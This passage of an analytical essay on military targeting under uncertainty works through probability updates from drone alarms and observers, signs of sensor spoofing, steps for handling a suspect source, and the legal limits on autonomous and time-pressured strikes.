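The old odds are 1 to 3, and the observer is nine times as likely to confirm a launcher as a decoy, so the new odds are 9 to 3, or 75 percent. If a second observer is equally accurate, makes unrelated errors and also confirms the object, the chance rises to about 96 percent. A rejection is also informative, because under 4 percent of the objects that the first observer rejects are launchers (0.9 of 25.2 on average).

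A second drone with the same camera and model would probably make the same 27 mistakes. If it confirms all 36 alarms, each one still has a 25 percent chance of being real.

Many second looks are only partly independent of the first. If 9 of the 27 decoys fool the observer for the same reason they fooled the drone, and the observer confirms 10 percent of the other 18, the confirmed objects include 10.8 decoys and 8.1 launchers, so the chance that a confirmed object is real is 43 percent. Sharing the error on a third of the decoys removes almost two thirds of the improvement that an independent second look would give.

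The observer's rates here are invented. An army could measure them only by testing observers on known launchers and decoys at combat distances. If distance makes the observer mistake half of the decoys for launchers, a confirmation raises the chance that the target is a real launcher only from 25 to 37.5 percent, which may not justify the danger to the observer.

### Signs that a source is false

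An operator may have reason to doubt a sensor before there is a second source to check it against. The warning signs depend on which part of the system an enemy has attacked, and most of them also have ordinary explanations.

| Part | Possible signs of spoofing or compromise | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | The position or clock jumps; signal power rises suddenly; the position conflicts with the camera or inertial sensors | Reflected signals, a damaged antenna, an old map |
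| Video | Shadows don't fit the hour; details repeat; frames are late or missing; the camera ignores a command to turn | A wrong clock setting, a weak link, a stuck mount |
| Computer | Unexplained restarts, new user accounts, changed settings, or readings that are unusually steady | Updates, maintenance, software faults |
| Database | A new date on an old entry; identical wording in several reports; no traceable origin | Copying, careless record-keeping |
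| Results | Strikes that leave no debris; fire from a position recorded as destroyed | A missed shot, or a replacement that has moved in |

How strongly a sign points to an attack depends on how common attacks are in the area. Suppose one of these signs appears in 80 percent of the hours in which someone is spoofing a receiver and in 2 percent of the other hours. Where spoofing happens in one hour out of 200, only about 17 percent of the hours with the sign involve spoofing. Near a front where it happens in one hour out of five, about 91 percent do.

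Operators don't need to be certain of an attack before they respond. Switching to another method of navigation causes little disruption, so it makes sense even when the chance of an attack is only 17 percent. Grounding every drone of the same type may not be justified at that level. If operators treated every sign of an attack as a full emergency, crews would soon learn to ignore the signs.

The absence of signs of tampering is only mildly reassuring, because a patient attacker tries not to cause any. A unit can still test each drone by having it film a landmark whose position the unit already knows. If the drone reports the landmark 400 metres from its true position, something is wrong with the navigation, the camera mount or the map. The unit should vary the landmark and the time, since an intruder who knows about the test could avoid interfering until it is over.

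### What to do with a suspect source

The first step is to stop relying on the suspect source, including in the software that combines sensor data. An operator gains little by ignoring a false position on the screen if the software still uses it. Everyone else who receives the data also needs to know that it is suspect. The restriction should cover only the data in doubt. If a drone's satellite receiver is suspect, its coordinates are unreliable, but its video may still correctly show a bus beside a tank.

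This limit is important because an enemy may want the operator to distrust a working sensor. A few obvious false signals are easier to produce than a convincing deception, and they succeed if the operator responds by switching off the best camera.

Next, the unit falls back on sources that the problem doesn't affect. It has to check what they share with the suspect source, such as a map, clock or database, and accept larger errors. If a drone has only its inertial sensors left, a target 300 metres from a farmhouse may soon be unsafe to attack. The enemy may also have prepared for the fallback, for example a switch from encrypted to unprotected satellite signals.

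Meanwhile, any attack that depends on the suspect source should stop. Crews hold their fire, and a weapon already in flight breaks off if it can do so safely. Targets approved based on that source lose their approval until someone verifies them again without it. Verifying them again may take only a few minutes if the remaining evidence was enough on its own.

Before anyone repairs or restarts the equipment, the unit should save the raw sensor data, the software logs and, if possible, the contents of the computer's memory, because a restart can erase the only trace of an intruder. Investigators also need the time from a clock that the suspect system doesn't control. In combat, a crew may have to restart a system to survive, and saving only the logs is then better than saving nothing.

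The last step, and probably the easiest to neglect, is to re-examine the source's earlier reports. The review has to go back to the last time somebody checked the source against ground truth, because the problem may have begun long before the first sign of it. If a drone produces 40 assessments a day and its last check was five days ago, 200 assessments are in doubt. Staff should first review targets that nobody has attacked yet, then damage assessments that influenced later decisions, and finally any pictures that entered a training set.

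A source can return to use once engineers have removed the cause, or rebuilt the system from copies they know to be clean, and the source has passed new tests. A few hours of normal output aren't enough, because an attacker who notices the investigation can stop for a while.

### When no observer can reach the site

Where a patrol would be too exposed, as near the front in Ukraine, the commander has to get independent evidence remotely. In the valley example, a second kind of sensor that flags 90 percent of launchers and 30 percent of decoys is three times as likely to flag a launcher as it is to flag a decoy, whereas the observer was nine times as likely. Two such sensors would therefore match one observer, but only if their errors were unrelated to each other and to the first sensor's.

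If there is time, a drone can gather some of the missing evidence by circling to the other side of the truck or watching until somebody drives it. The commander can also reduce the harm of a mistake by using a smaller weapon or waiting until the truck leaves the village.

If doubt remains after all this, the presumption of civilian use still applies, despite the lack of access. What was feasible affects how much checking the law requires, but it doesn't turn a house into a military target.

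### When an attack leaves seconds

A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives 50 seconds after a radar detects it 15 kilometres away. Nobody can trace sources and send an observer in that time, so the defenders have to do most of the checking beforehand. They can agree on safe flight corridors, make sure the crew can see the wider air picture and, at the start of each shift, test the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. Gaps in such precautions contributed to the Patriot crew shooting down the British Tornado by mistake.

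Defenders can also decide in advance which objects the system may engage without further human approval. A narrow rule might cover only objects that are heading for the ship and are too fast and too low to be an airliner. A person would have to decide whether to engage anything that could have people aboard, even if this put the crew at some risk. Türkiye said in Geneva that it understands the new UN text to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person has authorised beforehand.

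The law requires less of a crew with 50 seconds than of a planner with a week. But an army that had months to test its identification equipment and didn't can hardly excuse a mistake by citing only the lack of time at the last minute. Crews can also respond in ways that don't require certainty. A ship can turn, launch its own decoys and order people to take cover on a doubtful warning, because nobody dies if the warning is false.

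### When the weapon has no link

A drone without a communications link can't report a suspect sensor reading or receive an order to stop. If Daniels is right that connections will usually be poor or absent, this will become common. The people who launch such a drone have to finish their checks before launch and set limits that will stay safe as their information becomes outdated.

Duration is one of the limits the ICRC proposes for such weapons, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the search area once every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8 percent during a ten-minute search and about 39 percent during a one-hour search. Halving the area should roughly halve the arrival rate if traffic is spread evenly, but one busy road can make that estimate wrong.

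The drone's own equipment also needs checking before launch. Its crew can compare its reported position with a surveyed point and confirm that its software is the approved version and its stored map is current. They can also set it to abort under certain conditions, for example if its navigation sources disagree or the object beside the trees doesn't match the expected type. These measures protect against some faults and deceptions, but not against a decoy that the model misclassifies as the expected type.

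TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, an AI-controlled drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot was on standby with a continuous connection. The test is evidence that the software can choose a target unaided, but not that it is safe without a link, because the pilot could have intervened at any time and a test range has no unexpected civilians.

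Limits that people set before launch don't prevent harm if those people choose badly. Salon reported that in July, Russian operators selected a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area, and the drone's software picked the exact point to hit. The strike killed three civilians. Better recognition software would not have corrected the operators' decision to send the drone there.

Salon also reports that Ukrainian defence ministry rules require people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception". Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, who was then or had previously been defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had struck targets in Crimea with a drone that selects them without a radio link to a pilot. It is hard to see how a person could verify a target that late in such a flight. Either the rule has exceptions, or a check before launch counted as enough.

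### Delay also kills

The main objection to all this checking is that it gives the enemy time to act. A launcher that escapes during a 20-minute inspection may fire on a town that evening. Commanders who insist on another look can cause deaths, and these are easier to overlook than deaths from a mistaken strike because nobody can point to a single decision that caused them.

The objection is correct that delay does harm, and a commander can estimate how much. In the example of the 36 alarms, we can assume that the 27 false ones are civilian trucks carrying two people each, that each of the nine real launchers will kill ten people if it is left to fire, and that every attack destroys its target. Attacking all 36 objects at once would then kill 54 civilians, while attacking none of them would lead to 90 deaths.

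If the observer inspects them first, mistaken strikes kill about 5 people and the launchers the observer misses kill 9. If each of the other launchers has a 20 percent chance of firing during the inspection, the delay leads to another 16 deaths, for a total of about 31. Inspection remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 49 percent.

The law doesn't let a commander decide whether to attack just by adding up deaths like this. It forbids attacks on civilians even when they would reduce the total number of deaths, and no reasonable standard of certainty would permit an attack on an object that is 75 percent likely to be a civilian truck. The calculation is useful for deciding how fast an inspection must be and where to send the observer first.

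Within the law, the certainty a commander requires can vary with the harm of each error. Arkin's reasoning about when a robot should fire leads to a general formula:

Required chance = *W* / (*W* + *M*)

*W* is the harm of attacking the wrong object and *M* is the harm of wrongly holding fire. If a suspected launcher in an empty field could otherwise only be a decoy, a mistaken attack wastes a cheap drone. If wrongly holding fire is nine times as bad as that, the required chance that the object is a launcher is 10 percent, and the original alarm, at 25 percent, is enough. If the object may be a family's truck and a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the required chance is 90 percent. One observer's confirmation, at 75 percent, is then not enough, but two independent confirmations, at 96 percent, are.

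This flexibility is easy to abuse, because the commander estimates both harms, and during a battle every launcher may seem about to fire. An army can reduce the temptation by setting the thresholds before the operation for each type of target and its surroundings. A commander who wants to lower one during the fight would then have to give a reason, which investigators could later compare with what was at the site.
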